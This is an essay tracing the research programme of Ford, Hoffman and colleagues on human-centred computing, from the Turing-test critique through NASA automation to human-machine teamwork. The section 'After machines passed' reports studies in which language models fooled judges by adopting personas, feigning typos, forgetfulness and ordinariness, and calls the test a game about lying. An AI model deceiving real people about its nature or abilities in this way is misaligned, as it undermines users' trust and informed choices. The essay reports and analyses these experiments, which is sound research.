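# Human-centred computing: the research programme of Kenneth Ford, Robert Hoffman and their colleagues at IHMC

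## The 1990s: from imitating people to extending them

Human-centred computing (HCC) is an approach to designing computer systems. It aims to extend what people can perceive, think and do together, and treats the person, the machine and the setting as one system. Much of the thinking behind it comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute in Pensacola that began in 1990 as a unit of the University of West Florida. Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist, co-founded the institute. Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher then at the University of Illinois, wrote the early polemics with Ford and later moved to IHMC. Clark Glymour, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, joined them for a column in 1997. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies expertise, developed the idea with them in a series of magazine essays that started in 2001.

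Ford likes to read "AI" as "amplified intelligence". In *Amplified Intelligence*, an interview with Astrobiology Magazine, he described the work as "fitting technology to people instead of fitting people to technology". In the 1990s, Ford and Hayes thought the Turing test conflicted with this aim, even though the aim sounds uncontroversial.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange typed messages with a questioner, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the questioner. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often as before. Most later writers leave gender out and have the questioner try to tell a machine from a person. The machine succeeds if the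 questioner cannot. Philosophers have argued about nearly every part of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* covers the dispute over whether the test is a suitable goal for AI research at all.

### The case against the Turing test

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, an invited conference paper of 1995, Hayes and Ford took Turing's proposal literally and asked what researchers would have to do if they adopted his game as their goal. They could point to a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg that defined AI as building a system that reliably passes the test. They also conceded that colleagues would hardly take seriously anyone who named passing it as an immediate target. Their criticism of the test therefore concerns a background idea of success more than anyone's daily work, which makes it harder to prove.

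Their first argument comes from experimental psychology. Students learn early never to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing, because a null result may mean that there was nothing to find or that nobody looked hard enough. A pass in the imitation game is a null result. The judge finds no difference, either because the machine is intelligent or because the judge asked poor questions. Deciding which requires knowing what questions would have revealed a difference, and that is the puzzle about the nature of intelligence that Turing hoped to avoid. Hayes and Ford use colour words as an example. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women use more of them than men do, so a well-read judge will listen for "crimson" and "scarlet", and a man who wants to pass as a woman has to learn to say them. The game has no stable endpoint, because each newly published difference gives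 judges something else to listen for and players something else to learn. Hayes and Ford also thought the game could not measure progress, since a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose.

The competition makes matters worse, because to win, a machine has to persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. It has to monitor the impression it makes, hide any talent that people lack, and lie. Hayes and Ford wrote that the goal amounts to building "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner competition, a contest for conversation programs, sometimes mistyped a word, backspaced, and corrected it at human typing speed. They found the trick clever, but a strange thing to put at the centre of a science.

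Judges, meanwhile, keep changing. ELIZA, a very simple conversation program of the 1960s, struck some of its first users as quite human. By the 1990s any hint of ELIZA gave a program away at once, and some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-made paragraphs full of information. It is hard to say what the test measures except the ability to pass it. Hayes and Ford add that half of humanity would fail, since the judge has to call one of the two players a machine. (That only follows if both players are human, or if the machine is already as good as they are.)

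The research programme grew out of the paper's argument about usefulness. Hayes and Ford saw little use in imitating people, since there is no shortage of them, and held that the programs that had proved valuable by 1995 were valuable because they were unlike people. Yet critics called expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge in one narrow field, "brittle" because they worked only in that field, though nobody makes that complaint about other specialised tools. AI methods inside cameras and copiers did not count as AI. Hayes and Ford argued that without the goal of imitation, the field could aim for "superhumanly intelligent artifacts which we can use to amplify" our own abilities, as hydraulics amplify our muscles.

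They wrongly say that Turing asked for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time. His figure came from a forecast that by about the year 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast was never the criterion. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, but it is odd in a paper that promises to take Turing literally.

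A better defence of Turing starts from the judges' tendency to anthropomorphise. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2011), in *Anthropomorphism and AI*, observed that people readily see minds in machines, and that AI researchers do it too. This raises the problem of how to trust a demonstration of machine intelligence when the demonstrator is prone to make-believe. Proudfoot calls this the forensic problem of anthropomorphism and argues that Turing's game solves it. It might, because the judge talks to a machine and a person side by side and knows that one of them is a machine, so a habit of seeing minds everywhere gives the machine no advantage over the person.

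Proudfoot also has a reply to the complaint that everything depends on the judge. Turing wrote in his 1948 report on intelligent machinery, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot later called this a response-dependence view in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. Roughly, this means that what intelligence is, like what colour is, cannot be separated from how suitable observers respond. If that is right, the judge's influence on the result is not a flaw in the test's design.

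The two sides are arguably addressing different questions. Proudfoot defends the imitation game as a check on claims about machines, while Hayes and Ford attack it as a goal. Both could be right, since a fair test of such claims could still be a poor guide to building machines.

### The comparison with flight

Hayes and Ford used the history of aviation to explain why anyone would have tried to imitate people, and they retold the story for a wider public in *Scientific American* in 1998. For centuries birds were the only things known to fly with any skill, so would-be aviators fitted beaks and feathers and tried to make wings flap. Copying everything was sensible when nobody knew which features mattered. But Hayes and Ford argued that progress came when people stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, pitch and yaw,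 and solved them one at a time with unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Experiments with artificial flyers then led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, and only afterwards could anyone recognise a gull's wing as an example of one. Nobody minds that aircraft, which now fly at three times the speed of sound, cannot land on a branch or pass a Turing test for being a bird.

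Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of AI, had made the comparison earlier. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (Whitby, 1997), a chapter based on a 1990 conference paper, traces it to work he published in 1987 and 1988. He drew much the same moral, that researchers who imitate people build "intellectual statues" when the world needs intellectual tools. Unlike Hayes and Ford, he thought the Turing test had distracted AI researchers mainly between 1966 and 1973, and chiefly philosophers after that. If he is right, most working researchers had already left behind the goal that Hayes and Ford attacked in 1995.

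Whitby also saw that the comparison with aviation works only if AI has an account of intelligence that can be stated without reference to people or machines, and admitted that it had none. Aviation had a measure of success that did not depend on a comparison with birds or aeroplanes, and it later had aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford were more optimistic and gave computer science the role of aerodynamics, which was a prediction about how the field would develop.

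### Orthoses and prostheses

In 1997, the year Ford took up a post at NASA, he, Glymour and Hayes named their alternative "cognitive prostheses". Their column "Cognitive Prostheses" appeared in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of AAAI, the main American society for AI research. It was part of a series that Ford, Hayes and Agnew had opened with *On the other hand* (1996). The column defines a cognitive prosthesis as a computer system that extends a person's intellectual abilities in the way eyeglasses extend sight. Its boldest claim is that such tools give non-experts the abilities of experts.

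Eyeglasses are, strictly, an orthosis rather than a prosthesis. An orthosis, such as a leg brace, corrects or amplifies an ability that a person already has, while a prosthesis, such as a wooden leg, replaces one that is missing. *Toward Cognitive Prostheses* (Ford, 2009) still used "prosthesis" for both. *Cognitive Orthoses* (Ford, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) drew the distinction in a note and classed eyeglasses as orthoses. The distinction matters because the programme is supposed to settle whether a machine amplifies people or stands in for them.

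The introduction to the group's 2012 collected essays names three properties that make eyeglasses a good model: transparency, unity and fit. Glasses are transparent in the sense that the wearer looks through them without noticing them. As Ford said in his interview, we just see the world better. Unity means that the glasses and the wearer work as one system. The lens bends the light and the eye and brain process it, so an optician tests how well the patient sees with the glasses on.

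Ford and colleagues write more about fit than about any other property. They divide it into species fit, where one design suits nearly everybody, and individual fit, where the maker has to allow for differences between users. Eyeglass frames have species fit because nearly everyone has a nose and two ears, while the lenses have individual fit because they are made to a prescription. Ford complained that his own computer had little of either. He could not do without it, but it contained almost no knowledge of people, and he had to know a great deal about it and learn to type. In the 2015 article, they claim that goodness of fit determines performance more than any other characteristic. They give no measurements for this, and as a general rule it looks false, as their own chess example will show.

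Eyeglasses are also a limited model for reasoning aids. A lens only passes on what is there, and the wearer notices the blur if the prescription is wrong. A reasoning aid supplies conclusions, and a wrong one can look as convincing as a right one. Transparency then has a drawback, because people seldom check a tool they have stopped noticing.

### The person beside Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Ford and his colleagues took this as an example of their thesis, because with Deep Blue anyone can beat the world champion.

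A person who knew little more than the rules of chess could play Kasparov by typing his moves into Deep Blue and playing whatever it recommended. Ford has always insisted that what counts is the performance of the whole system, including the human, and by that measure she would do very well. But the whole system would play exactly as well as Deep Blue does without her, and anyone who can move a piece could replace her. Eyeglasses, by contrast, provide no vision without a wearer. In the later vocabulary of Ford and his colleagues, Deep Blue is at best a prosthesis for her, since it supplies a skill she lacks and she contributes none of the chess. The machine's strength also did not depend on how well it fitted her.

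It is better to judge a tool by what the person contributes while using it than by what is left when the tool is gone. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) notes that people can take some tools into their own minds, as they do with written language, maps and Arabic numerals, while other technologies do not leave their users stronger. Deep Blue's operator would fail a test of what is left, but so would anyone who takes off a pair of glasses, so the test is too strict for what Ford had in mind.

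In 1995 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins called it a commonplace that tools amplify the mind, in a passage McCarty (2019) quoted to an online discussion group in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*. Hutchins himself was wary of the idea. He argued that a tool seems to amplify the mind when we look at the product of the work, but that the process shows a person doing a different task with different abilities. That fits the chess case well. The claim that a machine gives non-experts the abilities of experts is true only of the results they can get. This matters when the machine makes a mistake, because an expert might catch a bad move and the operator cannot.

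Ford and Hayes could reply that they never objected to machines taking over tasks. In 1995 they looked forward to "useful idiot savants" that would mow the lawn and do the taxes. But in that case amplifying people and replacing their labour are not opposites, and the slogan is less useful for telling good designs from bad than it first appears.

A clearer case of amplification comes from outside IHMC. In *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, Neufeld, Callele and colleagues noted that little had been published on how to build such devices, and they built one. Anatomists make three-dimensional models by tracing the outline of an organ on successive thin slices of a body, which is slow and requires an expert. Automatic edge detection is faster, but finding and fixing its mistakes afterwards can take longer than tracing by hand. The group's program draws the outline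 as the user moves the mouse and colours it by confidence, with blue for settled edges, white for probable ones and yellow for uncertain ones. The user sees an error as it forms and corrects it or switches to manual tracing, so the method combines the program's speed with the user's judgement.

The researchers inferred the gain in productivity from the design, arguing that the worst case takes no more effort than tracing by hand. They wrote that as edge detection improves, the user will overrule it less often and the coloured line may become vestigial. A tool can therefore start as an orthosis and become something close to Deep Blue without anyone redesigning the partnership. Whether a machine amplifies its user depends on how good the machine is as well as on the designer's intentions, and machines have improved a great deal since then.

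### After machines passed

Whitby was wrong to think in 1997 that probably no machine would ever succeed in the imitation game, and Hayes and Ford were wrong to allow that human conversation might always be beyond computers. In experiments first circulated in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the judges picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and the old program ELIZA 23%. Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) reports that in a repetition with fifteen-minute chats and 205 new participants, GPT-5 reached 59%, LLaMa stayed at 56% and ELIZA fell to 17%.

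These figures answer one of the 1995 complaints, because the game does give a graded score when results are averaged over enough judges. ELIZA's low scores also support Proudfoot's argument. The program once charmed its users, but it fools few people when they can compare it with a real person.

Not everyone accepts that machines have passed the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Proudfoot, object that Turing set no time limit and that he compared the machine's success with that of a man imitating a woman, not with chance. They ran 37 trials of each game, the man's and the machine's, with no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge. This hardly conflicts with Jones and Bergen's results, because GPT-4-Turbo is an old model and its successor, GPT-4o, also did badly in their five-minute games, where judges took it for the human 21% of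 the time. A newer model has since done well with no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail, in 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided.

The Finnish result also illustrates the null-result problem. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' performance did not differ significantly from chance. Their figures give a 95% interval of about −0.30 to 0.36 for the identification score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so judges with a real but modest ability to spot the machine could easily have produced the same data. GPT-4.5's 73% does not have this weakness, because the judges in that study showed a clear preference for the machine.

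The machines succeeded largely as Hayes and Ford had said in 1995 that they would have to, by acting as artificial con artists. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said. Jones and Bergen told the successful models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Judges took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human being. Bergen suggested that the models could seem human but were less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment weakens that reading, since ChatGPT wrote its own instructions, which included forgetting details, avoiding lists, and trying to seem ordinary instead of intelligent. Its colloquial Finnish was especially effective. Judges cited colloquial language as a human trait in 23 exchanges and were right in two.

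Passing the Turing test has settled very little. Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, while Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a probe of cultural competence. Wellyanto and colleagues have moved on to a harder game, in which a program imitates a particular person to that person's friends. The program beat human impersonators in 7 of 10 rounds, a result that could be luck. Hayes and Ford were right to reject the test as a goal, because researchers who had pursued it would have expected more to follow from passing it.

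Hayes and Ford were mostly wrong about imitation as a route to artificial intelligence, and their analogy with flight does not fit language models. These models learn to imitate human writing by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of it, and they were built before anyone had a theory of thought comparable to aerodynamics. The same models can pass as people under one set of instructions and help people write emails and software under another. In the paper's defence, developers used imitation to train the models but did not need the Turing test to tell whether they had succeeded. Hayes and Ford had even said that the quarrel in machine translation between explicit representations of meaning and statistics over large bodies of text made no scientific sense, and that researchers should try whatever works. They did not foresee that the method that worked would produce systems that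 could both imitate people and extend their abilities.

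## 1997 to 2012: the NASA programme and the principles of human-centred computing

In January 1997 NASA asked Ford to develop and direct its Center of Excellence in Information Technology at the Ames Research Center in California. He was also associate director of Ames, and he returned to IHMC in 1999, according to *Ken Ford talks about AI, its critics, and research at IHMC* (2017), the notes to an episode of IHMC's podcast STEM-Talk. The centre began before Ford arrived, when Ken Munechika was director of Ames and budgets were shrinking, according to NASA's biography of Munechika. Ford brought his own view of what computers were for. In *Information Technology at NASA* (1998), the abstract of a talk, he described his colleagues' work as "making computational machines to extend human reach".

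Human-centred computing (HCC) became a named programme at Ames in these years. Its chief scientist from 1998 to 2013 was William Clancey, a cognitive scientist known for his research on expert systems (IRI, *William J. Clancey*). In *Human-Centered Computing*, Clancey (1999) defined HCC as a way of engineering computer systems that starts from the scientific study of how people and present-day computers differ. He compared its role in software engineering to that of architecture alongside structural engineering, because it specialised in "what to build". Its main rule of thumb was to study conversations between people and make them easier. Clancey had in mind groups of scientists and engineers working together at a distance, rather than a single user like the wearer of Ford's eyeglasses.

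HCC was also one of four parts of NASA's Intelligent Systems Program, alongside autonomous systems, the analysis of very large data sets, and new forms of computing such as quantum computing. In *An Overview of NASA's Intelligent Systems Program*, the programme's manager, Daniel Cooke, justified the programme by the distance to Mars. Radio signals take so long that controllers on Earth cannot step in when something unexpected happens, so a crew would have to take much of mission control along as software, which Cooke called "mission ops in a box". HCC research was meant to produce the best combined system of astronauts and computers, in which the machines "do what they do best" and free people for more creative work. Cooke thought people were good at connecting seemingly unrelated ideas, and computers at routine, tedious reasoning.

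Cooke's division of labour differs somewhat from the idea behind the eyeglasses. A computer that runs the ship while an astronaut explores gives her time, but it does not help her to see or think better. The division also depends on a list of things that computers do badly, which Cooke drew up around 2000. Ford's colleagues at IHMC later rejected dividing tasks between people and machines in this way.

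### Air and water at Johnson Space Center

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston had already tried something like Cooke's division of labour. In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues described two systems they had built and run for months at a time. Their article appeared in a 2002 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which Shafto and Hoffman (2002) introduced in *Human-centered computing at NASA*.

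Both systems used three layers of software running at once. A planner took goals from the engineers and worked out which tasks would achieve them. When a task came due, a sequencer broke it into steps that suited the current state of the equipment. The lowest layer carried out each step, for example by operating a valve, and checked that the command had worked. Results passed back up through the layers, so the planner could revise its plan.

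The first system managed oxygen and carbon dioxide in a 1997 test in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment supplied the other three. The software moved gases between the crew, the wheat, an incinerator for solid waste and several tanks. In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new system typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every four days, the total was a little under 20 hours a week, a cut of more than 80%. There was no control group, but chance differences between tests are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

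The second system recovered drinking water from waste water. It ran for 98.75% of the year from spring 2001 to spring 2002, so it was down for about four and a half days. One engineer at a time supervised it, mostly from an office, checking it three or four times a day and going to the laboratory when something went wrong.

People still had to calibrate sensors, move data logs between computers by hand three times a week, and adjust control strategies that nobody had tried over such long periods. The living components also caused surprises. Microbes clogged the water processor, and some of the wheat died when nutrients leached away. The engineers therefore needed to take over part of the system without shutting down the rest. They could suspend a single procedure or a whole subsystem, and the software kept monitoring while they worked so that it would register their changes. The software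 also had to stop injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber when someone was inside.

Schreckenghost and colleagues acknowledged that an engineer who supervises from a distance and rarely touches the controls knows less about what is happening and may lose the skill to deal with a fault. To address this, they designed software that summarised events in the engineers' own terms, for example by showing "blower valve" instead of the code v0102. They also designed a "proxy" for each engineer, a program that would use that person's role, location and preferences to decide which events were worth an interruption. By 2002 they had a prototype with three of the planned services. NASA's HCC programme paid for the work on proxies, but the gas system was already running in 1997, so the programme cannot be credited with the large saving in hours.

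That saving is also a measure of replaced labour. Schreckenghost and colleagues did not report whether engineers handled faults better with the software than they had alone. Ford's own standard was the performance of the whole system, including the human. The project showed that the automation was reliable, but not whether it improved that performance.

### The essays and the Triples Rule

In 1999 Ford assigned Hoffman to set out the principles of HCC. Hoffman did so mainly in "Human-Centered Computing", an essay series he edited with Ford and Hayes in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. About 45 essays had appeared by 2012, when Hoffman's *Collected Essays on Human-Centered Computing, 2001-2011* was published. Its publisher describes the book as 40 essays with more than three dozen coauthors. *Dr. Robert Hoffman*, a University of West Florida staff biography, gives his own total as 70 over twenty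 years.

Ford had a much smaller part in the writing. He co-wrote the first essay with two others and the 2002 Triples Rule essay with three. By early 2005 the department had put forward nine principles, and only one, the Aretha Franklin Principle, came from an essay that listed Ford as an author. Hoffman wrote the others with colleagues including the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, the psychologist Gary Klein and Hayes. Ford deserves credit for the aim and for commissioning the work, but Hoffman and his coauthors largely developed the principles.

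Hoffman, Hayes and Ford (2001) wrote the opening essay, *Human-centered computing*, in response to Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* They complained that the film revived the dream of the android just as many researchers were giving it up. They repeated the earlier doubts about the Turing test and raised the new question of whether intelligence has to be inside an individual thing, "either a headbone or a box", or belongs to people, machines and settings taken together.

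In *The triples rule*, Hoffman, Hayes and colleagues (2002) held that anyone who develops a system must treat the person, the machine and the context as a single unit of analysis. Engineers therefore have to study the work in detail before they build anything. In Houston's water system, for example, the same engineer could use the same control software in the control room or in an office, but in the office he needed summaries and alerts. Someone who studied only the software, or only the engineer, would have missed that need.

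Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that the idea was not new. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the department's regular authors, had been using a similar triad of agents, artefacts and the external world since 1988. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains that Woods does not think the three can be studied separately and then recombined. If he is right, general principles are hard to establish, because a finding about one combination of person, machine and setting may not hold for another.

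### Nine principles

Hoffman and Woods nevertheless brought the department's principles together in an essay of January 2005. The Aretha Franklin Principle, named after the singer of "Respect", comes closest to a creed: "Do not devalue the human in order to justify the machine ..." Ford and Hayes had concentrated on the first of these errors in the 1990s, so the second sentence is a useful correction. But the principle is little help with a case like the person beside Deep Blue, where praising the combined system would be flattery.

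Three principles concern what a tool should be like. Under the Sacagawea Principle, a tool should help people organise, search and explore information, reflect on what it means, and choose between courses of action. Under the Lewis and Clark Principle, a tool that gives guidance should arrange it by the user's main goals, so the user can see directly which decisions each goal involves. Under the Pleasure Principle, good tools feel direct to use and give a sense of flow and challenge.

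Two more principles concern knowledge. The Fort Knox Principle is that an organisation should treat the skill of its experienced workers like gold, collecting and preserving it, but should also share it. The practical problem, which Hoffman and his coauthor called the Tough Nut, is how to redesign a job so that recording what experts know takes no extra effort and the usual tasks become easier. The Janus Principle is that a system should not separate learning from doing the work. An automated water plant would go against this principle if the engineer supervising it got no practice with faults.

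The remaining principles describe what happens in a workplace. According to the Mirror-Mirror Principle, every participant in a work system forms a model of the other participants as well as of the process they control. The Envisioned World Principle states that new technology changes the conditions of work, sometimes for the worse, even when its designers have followed HCC. The Moving Target Principle adds that these conditions are always changing anyway. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, for example, but forecasters have to learn new methods, so a design that suited them a few years ago may not suit them now.

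### Stretched systems and e-mail

Hoffman and Woods used a tenth principle, the Principle of Stretched Systems, to argue that their generalisations rested on evidence. The principle is that people always push a work system to the limit of its capacity, so any improvement leads to faster and more intense work. Their example was a person who hopes that good voice recognition will let them cope with e-mail.

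As an invented example, suppose an office worker gets 40 messages a day and spends three minutes on each, or two hours in total. Voice recognition halves the time per message, so the same mail takes one hour. But if everyone else has voice recognition too and uses the hour saved to write more messages, the worker will soon get 80 a day, which again take two hours at a minute and a half each. The argument holds only if most correspondents have the tool and spend the time they save on mail. If they go home early instead, the load falls.

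Woods had stated the principle earlier, in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), and credited it to several researchers before him. His main example was a study of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that the armed forces had taken equipment designed to reduce fatigue and used it to demand more from its operators.

AI writing tools have since provided something close to the e-mail example. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues ran a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. They gave a random half of the workers Microsoft's Copilot, which can summarise and draft e-mail. Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on e-mail, or 31% less. Everyone who received the tool, however much they used it, spent 1.3 fewer hours on average. They did not write significantly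 more documents or spend more time in meetings. A companion analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that workers with the tool spent on average only 12 minutes less a week reading e-mail. They answered as many conversations as their colleagues, somewhat faster.

So an individual's improvement did not vanish within six months, which is evidence against the word "always". It is weaker evidence against the e-mail argument itself, because the median worker had only one close colleague with the tool and most correspondents could not have sped up. Dillon and colleagues found much the same pattern among workers who had more colleagues with the tool, but e-mail also comes from outside the team. The faster replies are also what one would expect to see first if the tempo were going to rise.

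Other studies found that workloads increased. Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school interviewed Xingqi Maggie Ye about her research with Aruna Ranganathan at a technology company of 200 people. Ye observed the company for eight months and held more than 40 interviews. She found that employees with AI tools took on tasks that others would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several jobs running at once. Extra effort could become the norm as expectations adjusted. These employees often expanded their own work without anyone asking, whereas commanders had demanded more in the Gulf War example. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the study on his blog, recognised the effect from his own use of AI and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

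ActivTrak, a company that sells employee-monitoring software, reports larger numbers. Its *2026 state of the workplace* (2026) compared the 180 days before and after 10,584 users adopted AI, and found that time spent on e-mail rose by 104%. These figures deserve less weight than the experiment, as there was no comparison group and people may take up AI because their workload is already growing. Fortune's *AI isn't reducing workloads, it's straining employees* (2026) reports increases of between 27% and 346% across all the kinds of work measured. If every kind rose by at least 27%, eight hours of measured work became more than ten, so the software may simply have been recording more of the day.

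The evidence supports a tendency but not an exceptionless law. A better test would give the tool to everyone in randomly chosen organisations, so that people and most of their correspondents had it at the same time, and track the volume of mail for at least a year.

### Are the principles laws?

Hoffman and Woods argued in the 2005 essay that the principles were scientific laws rather than mere tendencies, though they denied that designers could use them as recipes. They reasoned that the principles generalise from observation, apply to every work system of the relevant kind, and cover future cases as well as those already studied. They also thought the principles were connected, as the laws of a theory should be. For instance, if new technology changes the conditions of work, and those conditions are already changing, then designers are always aiming at a moving target.

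Unlike the laws of physics, the principles of HCC can be broken, and designers often break them. Hoffman and Woods admitted this and replied that it is impossible to build a "good" human-centred system that violates them. Whether the reply is circular depends on what "good" means. If a good system is one that follows the principles, the claim is true by definition. If "good" means something measured separately, such as fewer errors or quicker recovery from faults, one successful system that broke a principle would refute the claim. The water system might be an example, since it ran almost without interruption and a few checks a day from an office can hardly have given anyone a feeling of flow. Hoffman and Woods did not settle the meaning of "good" in the essay, and they left the definitions of key terms for later work.

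Woods had given a better answer in 2002. He conceded that his laws of cognitive work "appear optional", because designers can ignore them, but argued that the consequences are unavoidable: a design that breaks the laws will keep developers and users from reaching the performance goals they set themselves. This version is not circular, because those goals are set independently of the laws. But Woods also wrote that researchers notice the laws through what goes wrong when a design breaks them, and someone who mainly studies failures will not learn how many systems broke the same laws and worked well. Sanderson advises analysts to be ready for cases where the relationships are absent. This would help if researchers also looked for such cases among successful systems.

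Some of the principles, such as the Aretha Franklin Principle, could not be laws because they are instructions, and instructions are neither true nor false. Stretched Systems, however, is a claim about what happens to all work systems, good or bad, so a designer cannot violate it. Calling both of them laws hides the different kinds of support they need.

Researchers can test a principle about tools by turning it into a prediction, as Kim Vicente did in a 1991 experiment that Sanderson describes. Vicente's theory was that operators handle unexpected problems better when their display shows how a plant's purposes depend on its parts. He built two displays for the same simulated heating process, only one of which followed the theory, and compared how people performed with each. Researchers could test the Lewis and Clark Principle in the same way, by giving people identical guidance on two screens,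 with only one arranged by the user's goals. The support that Sanderson describes for Woods's laws is still mostly the field studies from which Woods and his colleagues inferred them.

Hoffman and Woods proposed a different test, which they called "forced inconsistency". Following some of the laws should never force designers to break another, and if it does, the theory may need repair. This test can expose a fault in the theory, but passing it would not show that the laws are true, because false statements can be consistent with one another. The theory may not pass. Suppose a team follows the Pleasure Principle and builds a tool that gives its users flow and challenge. By the Principle of Stretched Systems, people will then exploit the tool until its users are working at their limit, which in the e-mail example meant mental overload. The users would probably then lose their sense of flow.

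Later work by Hoffman and Woods allows more for such conflicts. In *Beyond Simon's Slice* (2011), they reported that their search for laws had led them to five basic trade-offs that limit the performance of every work system, which they used to organise the generalisations they had collected. Under this theory, a designer should expect to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. That makes it harder to maintain their 2005 claim that no good system can violate any of the principles.

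## 2004 to 2016: human-machine teamwork as the goal

The Triples Rule does not specify how a person and a machine should coordinate while they work. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) addressed this in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with what people do when they work together and asked which of those abilities a machine would need. Three of the five authors, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Hoffman, worked at IHMC. Ford co-edited the department throughout this period, but his colleagues wrote the papers on teamwork.

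### What a team player has to do

People who work together make what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, usually without saying so. They agree to pursue shared goals, to repair misunderstandings, and to signal if they are dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road, but turns on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to count on those rules being followed. To keep the agreement going, people must also be able to predict and direct one another's actions, and they need common ground, or shared knowledge and assumptions.

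A cleverer program can be harder to predict. If it keeps adjusting to its operator's way of working, the operator may be reluctant to adjust in return because it is harder to guess what the program will do next. Klein and colleagues thought people would readily hand tasks to a simple mechanism they could understand, but would hesitate to trust a complex one as much.

A machine is directable if people can change what it does as conditions change. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) later cited a field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. Only the robot could perform certain actions, and the scientists could not exert authority over it in those situations. One remedy Klein and colleagues favoured was a set of policies, which are explicit limits on a program's behaviour that people can change while it runs.

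Their example of common ground comes from an army exercise. An important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it. He had to telephone to check, which was an aide's job.

Klein and colleagues wanted automation to show, well before it failed, that it was working hard. If ice builds up on an aircraft's wing, for example, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble. An alarm set at a fixed threshold is of limited help, because it will usually go off too early or too late.

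They noticed that this went against the advice to build systems that people barely notice. It also goes against Ford's example of eyeglasses, which are good partly because the wearer forgets them. But glasses do not take over a task such as flying, and the more a machine does by itself, the stronger the case for making it noticeable.

Klein and colleagues did not think that any machine of 2004 or the foreseeable future could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They imagined that a machine might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does.

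### From levels of autonomy to interdependence

Around 2000, some of the same researchers had been trying to work out how best to divide initiative between person and machine. *Human-Centered Design for the Personal Satellite Assistant*, by Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues, described a softball-sized robot that would fly around a spacecraft, check the air, and help astronauts with their work. They planned to give it adjustable autonomy, so that it could take more or less initiative depending on the task. The ideal setting would need little of an astronaut's attention while leaving them confident that nothing would go wrong.

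By 2011 the group thought a machine's autonomy was the wrong thing to adjust. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) traced adjustable autonomy and several similar methods to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

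It is often unclear which of two arrangements belongs higher on the scale. A computer that lists options has already made much of the decision if it filters the list and the person has no other way to find out what the options are, even though it seems less autonomous than a computer that chooses between them. The scale also doesn't show what the person loses when the machine becomes more autonomous. If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the person loses both a chance to direct it and a view of the alternatives.

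Johnson and colleagues proposed that designers should look instead at interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on one another in a joint task. Some of it is "hard", as when a robot cannot lift a load alone. The rest is "soft", as when a partner who could manage alone still does better with a warning such as "watch your step". They suggested that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence, but offered this as an observation, without data.

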